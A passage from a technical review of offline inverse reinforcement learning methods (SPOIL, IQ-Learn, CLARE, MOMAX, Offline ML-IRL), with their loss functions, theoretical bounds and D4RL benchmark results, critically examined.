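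The other experiments used CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, with the same expert data and thinning as Garg and colleagues' tests. SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behaviour cloning. SPOIL, IQ-Learn and a third method, P²IL, used the same policy update and differed only in how they trained the Q-function, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new loss.

SPOIL beat cloning on the thinned demonstrations by about as much as IQ-Learn did, even though SPOIL's loss does not link neighbouring states. There must therefore be another way to beat cloning on these data, which makes it less clear that IQ-Learn's advantage comes from that link.

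Kang and colleagues ran GLADIUS on the same three tasks to test their prediction that cloning should win at pure imitation. With 15 demonstrations on LunarLander, cloning reached 107.4% of the expert's average score, IQ-Learn 106.5% and GLADIUS 106.1%. With one demonstration, GLADIUS reached 107.3% and cloning 103.4%. All three methods achieved perfect scores on CartPole. LunarLander scores varied by ten points or more between episodes, so most of these differences are too small to support a ranking. Repairing the levels of the Q-values greatly improved the inferred reward in the bus experiments but made little difference to imitation on these three tasks.

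In the control experiments, SPOIL's critic took a single gradient step each round instead of finding the worst Q-function in the class. Moulin and colleagues think an equivalent theorem is unlikely to hold for a gradient step, so the good results do not confirm the guarantee.

### The criticism of IQ-Learn

If the entropy bonus and the penalty on rewards are removed, IQ-Learn's objective is identical to SPOIL's loss. The two methods solve it from opposite sides. IQ-Learn finds the best policy for each Q-function and then searches over Q-functions, which means maximising the dual function

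$$g(Q) = \min_{\pi}\mathcal{L}(\pi;Q) = \mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\Big[Q(s,a) - \max_b Q(s,b)\Big].$$

SPOIL finds the worst Q-function for each policy and searches over policies, minimising $\max_Q\mathcal{L}(\pi;Q)$.

Moulin and colleagues object that the dual function can be very unsmooth, because the best action may switch abruptly as the Q-values change, and that IQ-Learn must therefore rely heavily on regularisation. They also see no clear way to turn a good value of $g$ into a guarantee about the resulting policy. A constant Q-function illustrates both objections. It gives $g(Q) = 0$, the highest possible value, but does not favour any action. SPOIL's objective, by contrast, is an upper bound on how far the policy falls short of the expert.

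The objection is weaker against the version of IQ-Learn that people use, which includes an entropy bonus. The bonus replaces the maximum with a smooth log-sum-exp, and the dual function becomes the cloning likelihood. A constant Q-function then gives a uniform policy, which fits the demonstrations badly. The cloning likelihood also has its own guarantees, although these depend on the policy class containing the expert.

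### A policy without a reward

SPOIL does not recover the expert's reward, and its Q-functions can't be used to derive it. Each Q-function is the critic's worst case against a particular intermediate policy, so applying the inverse soft Bellman formula to it would give a reward that no agent was optimizing.

The policy may not reveal the expert's preferences either. Moulin and colleagues describe a one-state example, intended to show the limits of cloning, in which five actions have the feature values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the true reward is proportional to the feature. The expert picks one of the two extremes 94% of the time. A softmax policy based on the feature cannot copy this, because its probabilities must rise or fall steadily from one end to the other. But the expert's average feature value is 0, the same as a uniform policy's. SPOIL starts from the uniform policy and, apart from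 sampling noise, leaves it unchanged. This policy matches the expert's return but does not help explain why the expert avoids the middle actions.

The guarantee also assumes that the function class contains the Q-function of every policy, including policies that take unseen actions and end up in unfamiliar states. When this holds, seven weights learned at the expert's states can be enough to compare thousands of untried actions correctly. Otherwise, the bound on the policy's shortfall grows by an amount of the same order as the class's largest error over all state-action pairs, and the demonstrations cannot reveal errors at pairs they do not contain. Moulin and colleagues ask whether the assumption could be limited to the state-action pairs the expert visited, or to the expert's own Q-function. They are not optimistic, given the many negative results for weaker assumptions of this kind in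 reinforcement learning theory.

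## CLARE: lowering the reward outside the data

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tries to control the reward outside the data, whereas GLADIUS leaves the reward of an unseen action to extrapolation and SPOIL computes no reward at all. *CLARE* introduced the term "reward extrapolation error" and attributes this error to demonstrations that cover few states, flexible networks that have no recorded rewards to learn from, and the many rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well.

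Conservative model-based reward learning (CLARE) trains the reward as a separate network instead of deriving it from a Q-function. It needs expert data, diverse data and a dynamics model trained on both. CLARE alternates between updating the reward and training a policy inside the dynamics model.

### The reward loss

For the current policy $\pi$, CLARE chooses the reward $r$ that minimises

$$L(r) = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^{\pi}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde d^{E}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde d^{D}}[\beta(s,a)\,r(s,a)] + Z\,\psi(r).$$

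Here $\hat d^{\pi}$ is the policy's occupancy measure inside the dynamics model, $\tilde d^{E}$ is the frequency of each state-action pair in the expert data, and $\tilde d^{D}$ is that frequency in the expert and diverse data combined.

The term with $\hat d^{\pi}$ lowers the reward wherever the policy goes in simulation, and the term with $\tilde d^{E}$ raises it on expert data. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also has both terms, although its rollouts normally come from the real environment. CLARE adds a weight $\beta(s,a)$ on each recorded pair, which raises the pair's reward if positive and lowers it if negative. The constant $Z$ equals 1 plus the average weight, so that the terms that raise the reward balance those that lower it, and $\psi$ penalises large rewards.

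Yue and colleagues prove that this contest between reward and policy moves the policy's simulated occupancy measure towards the target

$$\tau(s,a) = \frac{\tilde d^{E}(s,a) + \beta(s,a)\,\tilde d^{D}(s,a)}{Z}.$$

If every weight is zero, the target is the expert data alone. The weights therefore determine which behaviour the policy imitates.

In the implementation, $\psi$ is the average squared reward over the offline data and the simulated data combined. If the learner stored rewards in a table, setting the derivative to zero would give

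$$r(s,a) = \frac{\tau(s,a) - \hat d^{\pi}(s,a)}{2\,m(s,a)},$$

where $m$ is the pair's frequency in that combined set. Suppose half of the set is simulated. A pair that occurs only in simulation then gets a reward of exactly −1. In the two-state world, an inflated reward of +3 for "leap" would not last, because the policy would start leaping in the dynamics model and the loss would bring the reward down. LS-IQ's bound on rewards works in the same way, but LS-IQ has to try the action in the real environment.

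The reward of −1 does not depend on how good leaping is. An action as good as the expert's would also get −1 if the data did not contain it. As with LS-IQ, the formula leaves the reward undefined for a state-action pair that never comes up in training.

With continuous states, the table version would give −1 to almost every simulated pair, including those very close to the expert's, because simulated and recorded pairs almost never match exactly. CLARE depends on the network to give similar pairs similar rewards.

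### The return-gap bound

To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues first bound how much worse the policy can do than the expert. Let $J$ be the average reward under a policy's occupancy measure in the real environment, with every reward between −1 and 1. The gap $J(\pi^{E}) - J(\pi)$ is then at most twice the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures. (Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it runs from 0 to 1.) Splitting that distance into steps gives

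$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\big] + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat d^{\pi},\tilde d^{E}) + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde d^{E},d^{E}),$$

where $P$ is the true transition distribution and $\hat P$ is the dynamics model's. The right-hand side adds up the model's error along the policy's simulated path, the policy's distance from the expert data, and the distance between the expert data and the expert's true behaviour. The learner can reduce the first two by changing the policy, but only more demonstrations would reduce the last.

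The bound is loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies model error by 198, so an average error of 0.01 contributes 1.98, while the gap can never exceed 2. The bound is even looser for MuJoCo, where the true next state is a single point but the dynamics model predicts a Gaussian distribution, so the total variation distance between them is 1 everywhere. Yue and colleagues state the theory only for finite sets of states and actions. It does show that the method has to make a trade-off, because imitating the expert closely may take the policy into regions where the dynamics model is wrong.

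### From the bound to a threshold

Let $c(s,a)$ be the model's error at a pair, multiplied by the same 198, and let $c^{\min}$ be its lowest value. Suppose a small share of the target's visits moves from one of the expert's pairs to the pair with the lowest error. Each unit moved reduces the model-error term by $c - c^{\min}$, where $c$ is the value at the expert's pair, and increases the distance from the expert data by 2. The move lowers the bound only if $c$ exceeds $c^{\min} + 2$.

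The optimal target therefore drops every expert pair above that level, divides their share among the pairs with the lowest error, and leaves all other pairs unchanged. The weights are negative for the dropped pairs, positive for the lowest-error pairs and zero elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a difference in model error of about 0.01 is enough to drop a pair.

The proof minimises over all distributions of state-action pairs, including those no policy could produce. If the dynamics model is inaccurate only in the middle of a route, the optimal target distribution includes both ends of the route but not the middle. A policy can't get from one end to the other without passing through the middle, so it can only approximate this target.

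Nobody knows $c$ in practice. CLARE replaces it with the uncertainty estimate from MOPO, the largest variance predicted by any network in an ensemble of dynamics models, and compares it with a threshold $u$ that the user chooses. Suppose there are $N$ records in total, of which $N_E$ are expert records. Let $K$ be the number of records at or below the threshold and $M$ the number of expert records above it. The rule is

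$$\beta(s,a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{M N}{K N_E} & \text{if } c(s,a) \le u,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{N}{N_E} & \text{if } c(s,a) > u \text{ and the record is the expert's},\\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When an expert record is uncertain, the negative weight exactly cancels its expert term. The rule then divides the freed weight equally among all records whose uncertainty is below the threshold, regardless of who produced them.

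For example, a dataset might contain 5,000 expert records and 5,000 random ones. If 1,000 expert records exceed the threshold and 2,000 random records fall below it, random behaviour makes up about 7% of the target. If 4,000 expert records exceed it and the same 2,000 random records fall below it, random behaviour makes up 53%. A low threshold is meant to make CLARE more cautious, but it also directs the policy towards behaviour that the dynamics model predicts well, even if that behaviour is poor. If no expert record exceeds the threshold, every weight is zero and CLARE becomes ordinary maximum-entropy reward learning inside the dynamics model.

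### Training the policy

CLARE trains the policy with soft actor-critic on five-step simulations that start from states in the data. Each simulation uses networks drawn at random from an ensemble of five, chosen from seven for having the lowest prediction error on held-out data. After every 10,000 policy updates, the reward network gets five updates with a small step size, which Yue and colleagues found more stable.

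The CLARE paper reports that the algorithm converges in about 5 to 10 of these rounds. The reward network therefore gets only 25 to 50 updates, so it probably stops well short of the minimum that the theorems describe.

The policy's loss also includes a regulariser, in effect a behaviour cloning loss, which has a weight of 0.25 and pulls the policy towards actions in a subset of the offline data. Yue and colleagues say that it speeds up training but has no theoretical guarantee, and they don't compare results with and without it. Some of CLARE's caution may therefore come from cloning instead of the reward.

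CLARE does not add pessimism to the Q-function. It uses short simulations, and Sims and colleagues found that in simulations of this kind, states reached only at the last step have untrained values. The reward loss lowers rewards at simulated state-action pairs, but it does not apply to these states because no action has been simulated from them yet.

### Scores on D4RL

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four MuJoCo tasks: Walker2d, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. Each learner received 10,000 transitions sampled at random from D4RL. The transitions were either all expert, half expert and half medium, or half expert and half random. The scores are average returns over seven random seeds. For the two mixtures, the "data" column gives the score of the non-expert half.

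| Tuples | Task | Data | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning | EDM | AVRIL | MOMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random | Walker2d | 1.9 | 2873.8 | 256.9 | 17.8 | 165.5 | 100.9 | −525.4 |
| | Hopper | 18.4 | 1891.5 | 523.6 | 110.2 | 178.8 | 178.3 | 0.7 |
| | Ant | −64.4 | 1960.0 | −247.2 | −427.6 | −3000.9 | 1000.1 | 113.8 |
| | Half-Cheetah | −505.1 | 1113.7 | 123.9 | −86.7 | −346.7 | −1093.5 | −11.0 |
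| Expert and medium | Walker2d | 3496.3 | 3613.4 | 1676.8 | 1674.2 | 175.7 | 184.0 | 19.6 |
| | Hopper | 1422.7 | 2135.0 | 2049.8 | 947.0 | 194.4 | 183.7 | 27.6 |
| | Ant | 3969.0 | 3879.4 | 222.2 | 2146.0 | −3001.5 | 1001.0 | −33.2 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 4667.8 | 4888.6 | 2957.7 | 2375.0 | −298.3 | −1195.6 | −0.2 |
| Expert only | Walker2d | 5010.4 | 4990.5 | 2445.4 | 1665.7 | 189.7 | 194.1 | 23.2 |
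| | Hopper | 3603.2 | 2604.5 | 2854.4 | 1436.1 | 192.5 | 183.9 | 34.5 |
| | Ant | 5172.8 | 3940.3 | 375.4 | 1797.9 | −3000.6 | 1000.2 | 48.1 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 10748.7 | 4975.1 | 3750.5 | 242.4 | −299.5 | −619.0 | −0.4 |

CLARE had the best score in eleven of the twelve cases. IQ-Learn beat it on Hopper with expert data, and CLARE's lead on Hopper with medium data is small enough to be noise. On Half-Cheetah with expert data, CLARE beat every other method but reached only 46% of the expert's score.

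The baselines were weak, which makes CLARE's lead harder to interpret. EDM, an imitation method that fits an energy function to the expert's behaviour, and AVRIL, which learns a probability distribution over rewards, had scores that barely changed with the data on most tasks. AVRIL's score of 1,000 on Ant is about what the simulated robot would get by standing still for a whole episode.

Behaviour cloning scored 17.8 on Walker2d with random data and 1674.2 with medium data, although each mixture contains 5,000 expert tuples. It evidently copied the diverse half of the data too. CLARE treats the expert tuples separately, so part of its lead in the random mixtures comes from distinguishing expert data from the rest.

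Cloning also did badly on expert data alone in Yue and colleagues' test, scoring 242.4 on Half-Cheetah and 1436.1 on Hopper. It scored much higher in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), where Zeng, Li and colleagues ran it on 10,000 expert transitions from agents they had trained themselves. There it reached 4935.6 on Half-Cheetah and 3236.7 on Hopper. The comparison is rough because the experts differed and Zeng and colleagues used whole episodes instead of scattered tuples. But with their scores, cloning would have matched CLARE on Half-Cheetah and beaten it on Hopper, while CLARE would still have led clearly on Walker2d.

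### The effect of the threshold

Yue and colleagues scaled the uncertainty estimate from 0 to 1, tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in every case, and kept the one with the highest score. An offline learner could not choose the threshold this way, because computing the score requires the simulator and the true reward.

This selection does not explain CLARE's lead. CLARE would still have been the best method in eleven cases with the threshold fixed at 0.6, and in ten with it fixed at either 0.4 or 0.8. But the threshold greatly affected individual scores. On Walker2d with random data, CLARE scored 2989.8 at 0.6 and 1083.2 at 0.8.

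In a separate test on expert data, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1, Yue and colleagues conclude that performance improves as the threshold falls. In their tuning results, however, the middle value, 0.6, was best in nine of the twelve cases. Ant with expert data scored 2747.1 at 0.4, 3925.9 at 0.6 and 3330.5 at 0.8, so the lower, more cautious threshold reduced performance more than the higher one did. This may be because, with expert data only, a low threshold removes part of the expert's behaviour from the target and concentrates the reward on the rest.

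Removing the weights altogether made performance worse and training less stable in a test with 5,000 expert and 50,000 medium tuples. This is better evidence for the weights than the comparison with other methods, because much less changes between the versions with and without them.

### Learning from mediocre data

The diverse data helped only when they contained reasonable behaviour.

| Task | 5,000 expert | With 5,000 random added | With 5,000 medium added | 10,000 expert |
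|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2858.3 | 2973.9 | 3613.5 | 4990.6 |
| Hopper | 1885.8 | 1891.6 | 2135.1 | 2604.6 |
| Ant | 1978.1 | 1960.1 | 3879.5 | 3940.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1714.3 | 1113.8 | 4888.6 | 4975.2 |

Random data made almost no difference on three tasks and lowered the Half-Cheetah score by about a third. If the main benefit of diverse data were a better dynamics model, random data should have helped too, because they include the outcomes of unusual actions. The Walker2d score with random data is 100 higher here than in the main results, probably because of a typing error in one of them.

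Yue and colleagues say that medium data supply some good actions and let CLARE generalise safely beyond the expert's states. Zeng and colleagues, however, argue that when expert data are scarce, CLARE imitates all the data, including the poor parts. The weighting rule makes this likely because it distributes the freed weight without regard to who produced each record. With 5,000 expert records and a million diverse ones, nearly all of that weight would go to the diverse data.

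CLARE's scores fit this criticism. In the mixtures with medium data, it scored within 5% of the medium data on Walker2d, Ant and Half-Cheetah. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues fixed the medium data at 50,000 tuples and varied the number of expert tuples. On Half-Cheetah, CLARE scored 4753.9 with 2,000 expert tuples and 5206.5 with 10,000, both close to the medium level of 4667.8, and it reached the expert's level only with 50,000.

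Zeng and colleagues also ran CLARE's official code with full D4RL datasets as the diverse data and 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 expert transitions. CLARE scored below behaviour cloning in 17 of 18 settings on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, but above it in seven of nine on Hopper. On Half-Cheetah with the medium dataset and 5,000 expert transitions, CLARE scored 841.5 and behaviour cloning scored 4471.7.

Imitating the wrong data cannot fully explain that score of 841.5, because a policy that faithfully copied the medium data would score more than 4,000. Zeng and colleagues' other explanation is that matching an occupancy measure inside an inaccurate dynamics model can produce a bad policy. They trained the model on the diverse data alone, whereas Yue and colleagues also used the expert data. A model trained without the expert's states would probably be uncertain about them, and CLARE would then discard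 many of the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues do not report how they set the threshold, so poor tuning is also possible.

### Training a new agent on the learned reward

A good offline score does not show that the reward is right, because the cloning term and the starting states also keep the policy near the data. Yue and colleagues therefore used the learned reward to train soft actor-critic online in the real simulator. The agent learned well, and training was more stable than with the true reward. They attribute the stability to the penalty on risky behaviour.

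This is a better test of reward extrapolation error than the offline scores. A new agent visits many states that are not in the data, and it would exploit any large false reward it found there. It can also correct its own Q-values by acting, so if it fails, Q-value errors are a less likely cause.

But a reward can pass this test without resembling the true one. SQIL, for example, trains imitating agents with rewards of only 1 and 0. A reward that is high near the data and low elsewhere would similarly lead an agent back to the expert's behaviour. Yue and colleagues do not report a correlation between the learned reward and the true one, or test the learned reward in an environment with different dynamics, where imitating the expert might no longer be right.

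### MOMAX: an offline algorithm inside reward learning

A simpler design would keep maximum-entropy reward learning unchanged and use an existing offline algorithm to handle the missing data. Yue and colleagues built this as a baseline called MOMAX. It uses no weights in the reward loss and trains the policy with COMBO, which lowers Q-values at simulated state-action pairs outside the data.

MOMAX failed on almost every task. It never scored above 113.8, and five of its twelve scores were negative. On Half-Cheetah it scored between −11.0 and −0.2, about what an agent would earn by not moving. Its best result was on Ant with random data, where it beat IQ-Learn, behaviour cloning and EDM only because they scored below zero. It also did badly in another comparison with 10,000 expert and 10,000 medium tuples.

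Yue and colleagues conclude that methods designed for online reward learning do not transfer easily to fixed data. Pessimistic Q-values might even make the reward worse, because the reward loss lowers rewards only where the policy goes in simulation. If COMBO keeps the policy near the data, the simulations contain few unseen actions, and the loss does little to correct their rewards. The same thing happened in the two-state world when the sampled policy never leapt and the reward of "leap" stayed at +3.

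That mechanism would explain a bad reward better than a bad policy, because COMBO would still steer the policy away from unseen actions. A very strong conservative penalty should also make the policy behave more like a cloned one. Yet on Walker2d with expert data, MOMAX scored 23.2 and cloning scored 1665.7, so something else probably went wrong in training.

One possible cause is that the reward keeps changing. COMBO was designed for a fixed reward, but here each reward update leaves the Q-function fitted to an old one. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that changing rewards distinguish this setting from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but reports that offline algorithms worked well inside reward learning when the policy could collect fresh experience. *Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning as Online Fine-Tuning*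 (Rafailov et al., 2023) likewise reports that conservative algorithms improved performance and safety on a long robot-manipulation task learned from images. *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* (2024) suggests that this works because a learner with expert data does not need to explore much. A changing reward is therefore not enough by itself to make the combination fail, although fresh data may correct errors that a fixed dataset cannot.

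Zeng and colleagues provide a closer counterexample. Their method runs MOPO inside reward learning without new interaction, and it nearly matched the expert on Half-Cheetah. They keep MOPO's uncertainty penalty separate from the learned reward. Their dynamics model also had far more data than MOMAX's, and they used MOPO settings that an earlier study had carefully tuned.

Poor tuning could easily have hurt MOMAX. Yue and colleagues say they tuned IQ-Learn, EDM and AVRIL, but they do not describe any tuning of MOMAX, which they included "to demonstrate the poor performance of the naive approach". COMBO's penalty has to suit the size of the rewards, and an inferred reward has no fixed size, so a setting that works early in training may be far too strong or too weak later. CLARE also had a cloning term to steady the policy, and they do not describe one for MOMAX.

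Two further runs would narrow down the cause of MOMAX's failure. Training COMBO on the same 10,000 tuples with the true rewards would show whether it can learn from so little data. Training it with CLARE's final reward, held fixed, would show whether the changing reward caused the failure. Yue and colleagues report neither run, so MOMAX's scores are evidence only against one combination of algorithms on small datasets, not against offline algorithms in reward inference generally.

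## Offline ML-IRL: keeping the penalty out of the reward

CLARE lowers the reward outside the data, so anyone who reuses that reward also gets the penalty. Offline ML-IRL, the maximum-likelihood method that Zeng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2023, penalises uncertain actions only while training the policy and outputs a reward without the penalty. But it fits that reward using the behaviour of the policy trained with the penalty, so the penalty can still affect the reward indirectly.

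### A reward fitted through a cautious policy

The method first trains an ensemble of dynamics models on diverse data. From the ensemble it computes a penalty $U(s,a)$, which is zero or negative and is most negative where the models are uncertain. It then solves two nested problems:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + U(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

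The inner problem takes a reward $r_\theta$ and finds the policy that maximizes the sum of reward, penalty $U$ and entropy inside the dynamics model $\hat P$. The outer problem adjusts the reward until that policy makes the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible. The experiments use MOPO's penalty for $U$.

The inner policy is a softmax, so $\log\pi_\theta = Q_\theta - V_\theta$. Summed along an expert's path, these values would cancel as they did for IQ-Learn, leaving only the first. But the Q-function uses next states from $\hat P$, while the expert moved through the real environment $P$, so a remainder is left:

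$$L(\theta) = \hat L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}[V_\theta(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V_\theta(s')]\Big],$$

$$\hat L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

Because $P$ is unknown, the learner drops the remainder and maximises the surrogate likelihood $\hat L$. Following the gradient of $\hat L$ raises the reward along the expert's path and lowers it along the policy's simulated path, as the first two terms of CLARE's loss do.

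Like adversarial methods, the algorithm alternates between the two problems. It improves the policy a little, draws one expert trajectory and one simulated trajectory, and moves the reward a small step along the difference between their reward gradients. In the experiments, each reward step followed 20 episodes of MOPO.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/2}$ over $K$ rounds, down to a floor set by the largest error in the learned Q-function over all states and actions, including unseen ones. That error is measured against the Q-function that is correct inside the dynamics model, and the learner can query this model for any action. Short simulations can leave untrained values at their last states, but otherwise the unseen-action problem reduces to model error, which the penalty is meant to address.

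### The coverage theorem

The error from dropping the remainder has an upper limit:

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)| \le \frac{\gamma C_v}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[\lVert P-\hat P\rVert_1\big], \qquad C_v = \frac{C_r + C_u + \log|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\gamma},$$

where $C_r$ and $C_u$ bound the sizes of the reward and the penalty, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Only model error at the expert's own state-action pairs matters.

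For finite states and actions, this leads to a sample-size result. Let $\Omega$ be the set of pairs the expert visits and $\mathcal{S}^E$ the set of states. Suppose the transition data contain more than $N$ examples of every pair in $\Omega$, with

$$N\,|\Omega| \;\ge\; \frac{4\gamma^2 C_v^2 c^2\,|\Omega|\,|\mathcal{S}^E|}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta},$$

where $c$ depends on $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward that maximises the surrogate has a true likelihood within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as much data. Because $C_v$ itself contains $1/(1-\gamma)$, the requirement grows roughly as the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

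Zeng and colleagues conclude that the data need not cover every state and action. This relaxes the requirement less than it seems to, because a softmax expert takes every action with some probability, so $\Omega$ contains every action in every state the expert can reach. In the two-state world, $\Omega$ contains "leap", so the theorem requires more than $N$ recorded leaps, although diverse data can supply them.

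The theorem also bounds only the likelihood, not the error in the reward. A policy can be close to the expert's even when the inferred reward of a rare action is badly wrong. In state B, inferring a reward of −5 for "leap" instead of −3 increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's policy to the learner's by only 0.02.

The theorem also does not show why a penalty should help. The penalty enters the sample-size condition only through $C_u$, so a larger penalty requires more data.

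### Scores on D4RL

Zeng and colleagues used D4RL's medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for three MuJoCo tasks, and added 1, 5 or 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each from their own experts. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, which matches the expert's occupancy measure, used only the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues left out IQ-Learn's results because its performance was unstable. The table gives returns with five demonstrations, averaged over six random seeds.

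| Task | ML-IRL, medium | ML-IRL, medium-replay | ML-IRL, medium-expert | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2453 | 3046 | 3347 | 2801 | 3073 | 3512 |
| HalfCheetah | 7641 | 9237 | 11231 | 4472 | 1125 | 12175 |
| Walker2d | 3989 | 3995 | 4201 | 2329 | 3191 | 5384 |

Offline ML-IRL had the best score in all six HalfCheetah and Walker2d settings, where CLARE scored between 237 and 960. It did not have the best score in any Hopper setting, and CLARE beat it by three points on Hopper with medium-expert data. Two of CLARE's HalfCheetah scores are identical to the second decimal place with five and ten demonstrations, so they may not come from separate runs.

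The results are consistent with the theorem's focus on coverage. Offline ML-IRL did better on HalfCheetah and Hopper with medium-replay data than with medium data, even though medium-replay data include much worse behaviour. The more varied behaviour probably produced a better dynamics model. On HalfCheetah with medium data, the method scored 7690 with one demonstration and 7706 with ten, so the extra demonstrations hardly helped. With medium-expert data it reached 10812 with a single demonstration, but it used more expert data than that, because the dynamics model was trained on the whole medium-expert dataset, half of which came from an expert.

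The experiments don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Zeng and colleagues report no run with it switched off.

### How the reward can cancel the penalty

The likelihood depends on the reward and the penalty only through their sum, $\tilde r = r + U$, which Zeng and colleagues introduce in an appendix to shorten their proofs. This matters for the design because a reward network that can represent any function can cancel the penalty. If $\tilde r^{*}$ is a sum that makes the demonstrations most likely, the learner can reach it under any penalty by choosing $r = \tilde r^{*} - U$. The fitted policy is then no more cautious than it would be without a penalty, and the reported reward is too high by exactly the size of the penalty.

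In state B, the expert's choices require a gap of 4 between "stop" and "leap". If the model is uncertain about leaping and applies a penalty of 2 to it, a reward gap of 2 is enough to explain the same choices. An agent that later uses this reward without the penalty leaps 12% of the time instead of 1.8%. If the penalty falls on "stop" instead, the reward gap becomes 6, and stopping looks better than it is.

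The expert's usual action can realistically incur a penalty. The dynamics model learns only from the diverse data, and if those data come from a half-trained walker, they may never include the expert's fast, stable gait. The penalty on that gait is then large, and the inner agent will copy the expert only if the reward is large enough to outweigh it. So this reward can also depend on where data were scarce. CLARE tends to give low rewards to poorly covered regions, whereas offline ML-IRL can give inflated rewards to those the expert visited anyway.

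The inner problem models the expert as avoiding gaps in the learner's dataset, even though the expert knew nothing about that dataset. When the expert confidently does something the learner has little data about, this model can account for the choice only by assigning it a high reward.

The penalty slows the correction of bad guesses about actions the expert never took, as COMBO's penalty may have done in MOMAX. In the earlier example, where "leap" is overrated at +3, a penalty of 5 cuts the simulated policy's rate of leaping from 88% to 5%, so the correction starts about 19 times more slowly.

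A real reward network probably cancels only part of the penalty, because it has limited flexibility and training stops early. But a less flexible reward can spread the error to other states. Suppose B comes in two versions that are visited equally often and must share the same rewards, and only one has a penalty of 2 on leaping. The best fit is then a reward gap of 3.42 instead of 4. The fitted policy leaps too rarely in the version with the penalty (0.4%) and too often in the version without it (3.2%), even though the model was accurate there.

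One could easily measure how much cancellation occurs by training with several penalty strengths and comparing the inferred rewards on the expert's transitions. If the rewards rise one for one as the penalty grows, the penalty is not separate from the reward in practice. Zeng and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Which reward to carry to new data

In the paper's test of reward reuse, a reward learned with medium-expert data supplied the labels for every transition in the medium-replay data, and MOPO then trained policies on the labeled data. These policies did about as well as those that offline ML-IRL learned directly from the medium-replay data.

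This shows that the reward is useful beyond the dataset that produced it, but it is an easy test of whether the penalty stayed out of the reward. The medium-expert data cover the expert's states well, so there was little penalty for the reward to cancel. MOPO then added a new penalty, and the environment did not change. A harder test would be to learn the reward from medium data and reuse it with medium-expert data, because any bonus for gaps in the medium data would remain after the new data had filled them.

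To learn a policy for the same environment from the same data, one should use the sum of the reward and the penalty, because the method fitted that sum to the demonstrations. With new data, one would want a reward that reflects only the expert's preferences, combined with a new penalty for whatever the new data leave uncertain. The same applies to a changed environment, but the reward then also needs an anchor or some other assumption to fix its level in each state.

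A data-support penalty does not belong in a reward meant for reuse, because it reflects the learner's ignorance at one moment, and new data can make it obsolete without any change in what the expert wanted. Offline ML-IRL's goal of a separate reward is right, but subtracting the penalty at the end does not guarantee one. Training the dynamics model on the expert's transitions as well, as CLARE does, would be a simple improvement because it should shrink the penalty where the expert acted. Removing the penalty while fitting the reward would be riskier, because the simulated policy could exploit errors in the model, and the gradient would then lower rewards in those places.

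### Learning pessimistic dynamics with the reward

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) removes the explicit penalty and instead estimates the reward together with the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, under a prior assumption that those beliefs are accurate. When this assumption is strong, the estimated dynamics are accurate on the data and as unfavourable as possible to the learner elsewhere. An action the data don't support then gets a low value because the model predicts a bad outcome.

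This moves the ambiguity without removing it. Wei and colleagues point out that a high reward and an overly optimistic prediction can explain the same choice. They show the effect in a five-by-five grid where the only reward is in one corner. A learner that fixed its dynamics model before inferring rewards placed 39% of its reward weight on the goal and the two squares next to it, and 11% on a square three steps away. A learner that estimated both together, with a moderately strong prior, placed 91% on the goal and its two neighbours.

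On D4RL, at least one of the two algorithms from Wei and colleagues did best in six of nine settings. They copied the scores for offline ML-IRL and CLARE from Zeng and colleagues, who had used different experts, so small differences mean little. Offline ML-IRL was clearly better on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data. Wei and colleagues suggest that the worst-case dynamics may have been too pessimistic there because the data cover the expert's behaviour poorly. If so, coverage of the expert's states matters for this form of pessimism too.

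### Distributional rewards

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward of each action as random and infer its whole distribution. Their method, DistIRL, compares the total returns of the expert and the policy through

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_{E}(z) - F_{\pi}(z)\big]_{+}\,dz,$$

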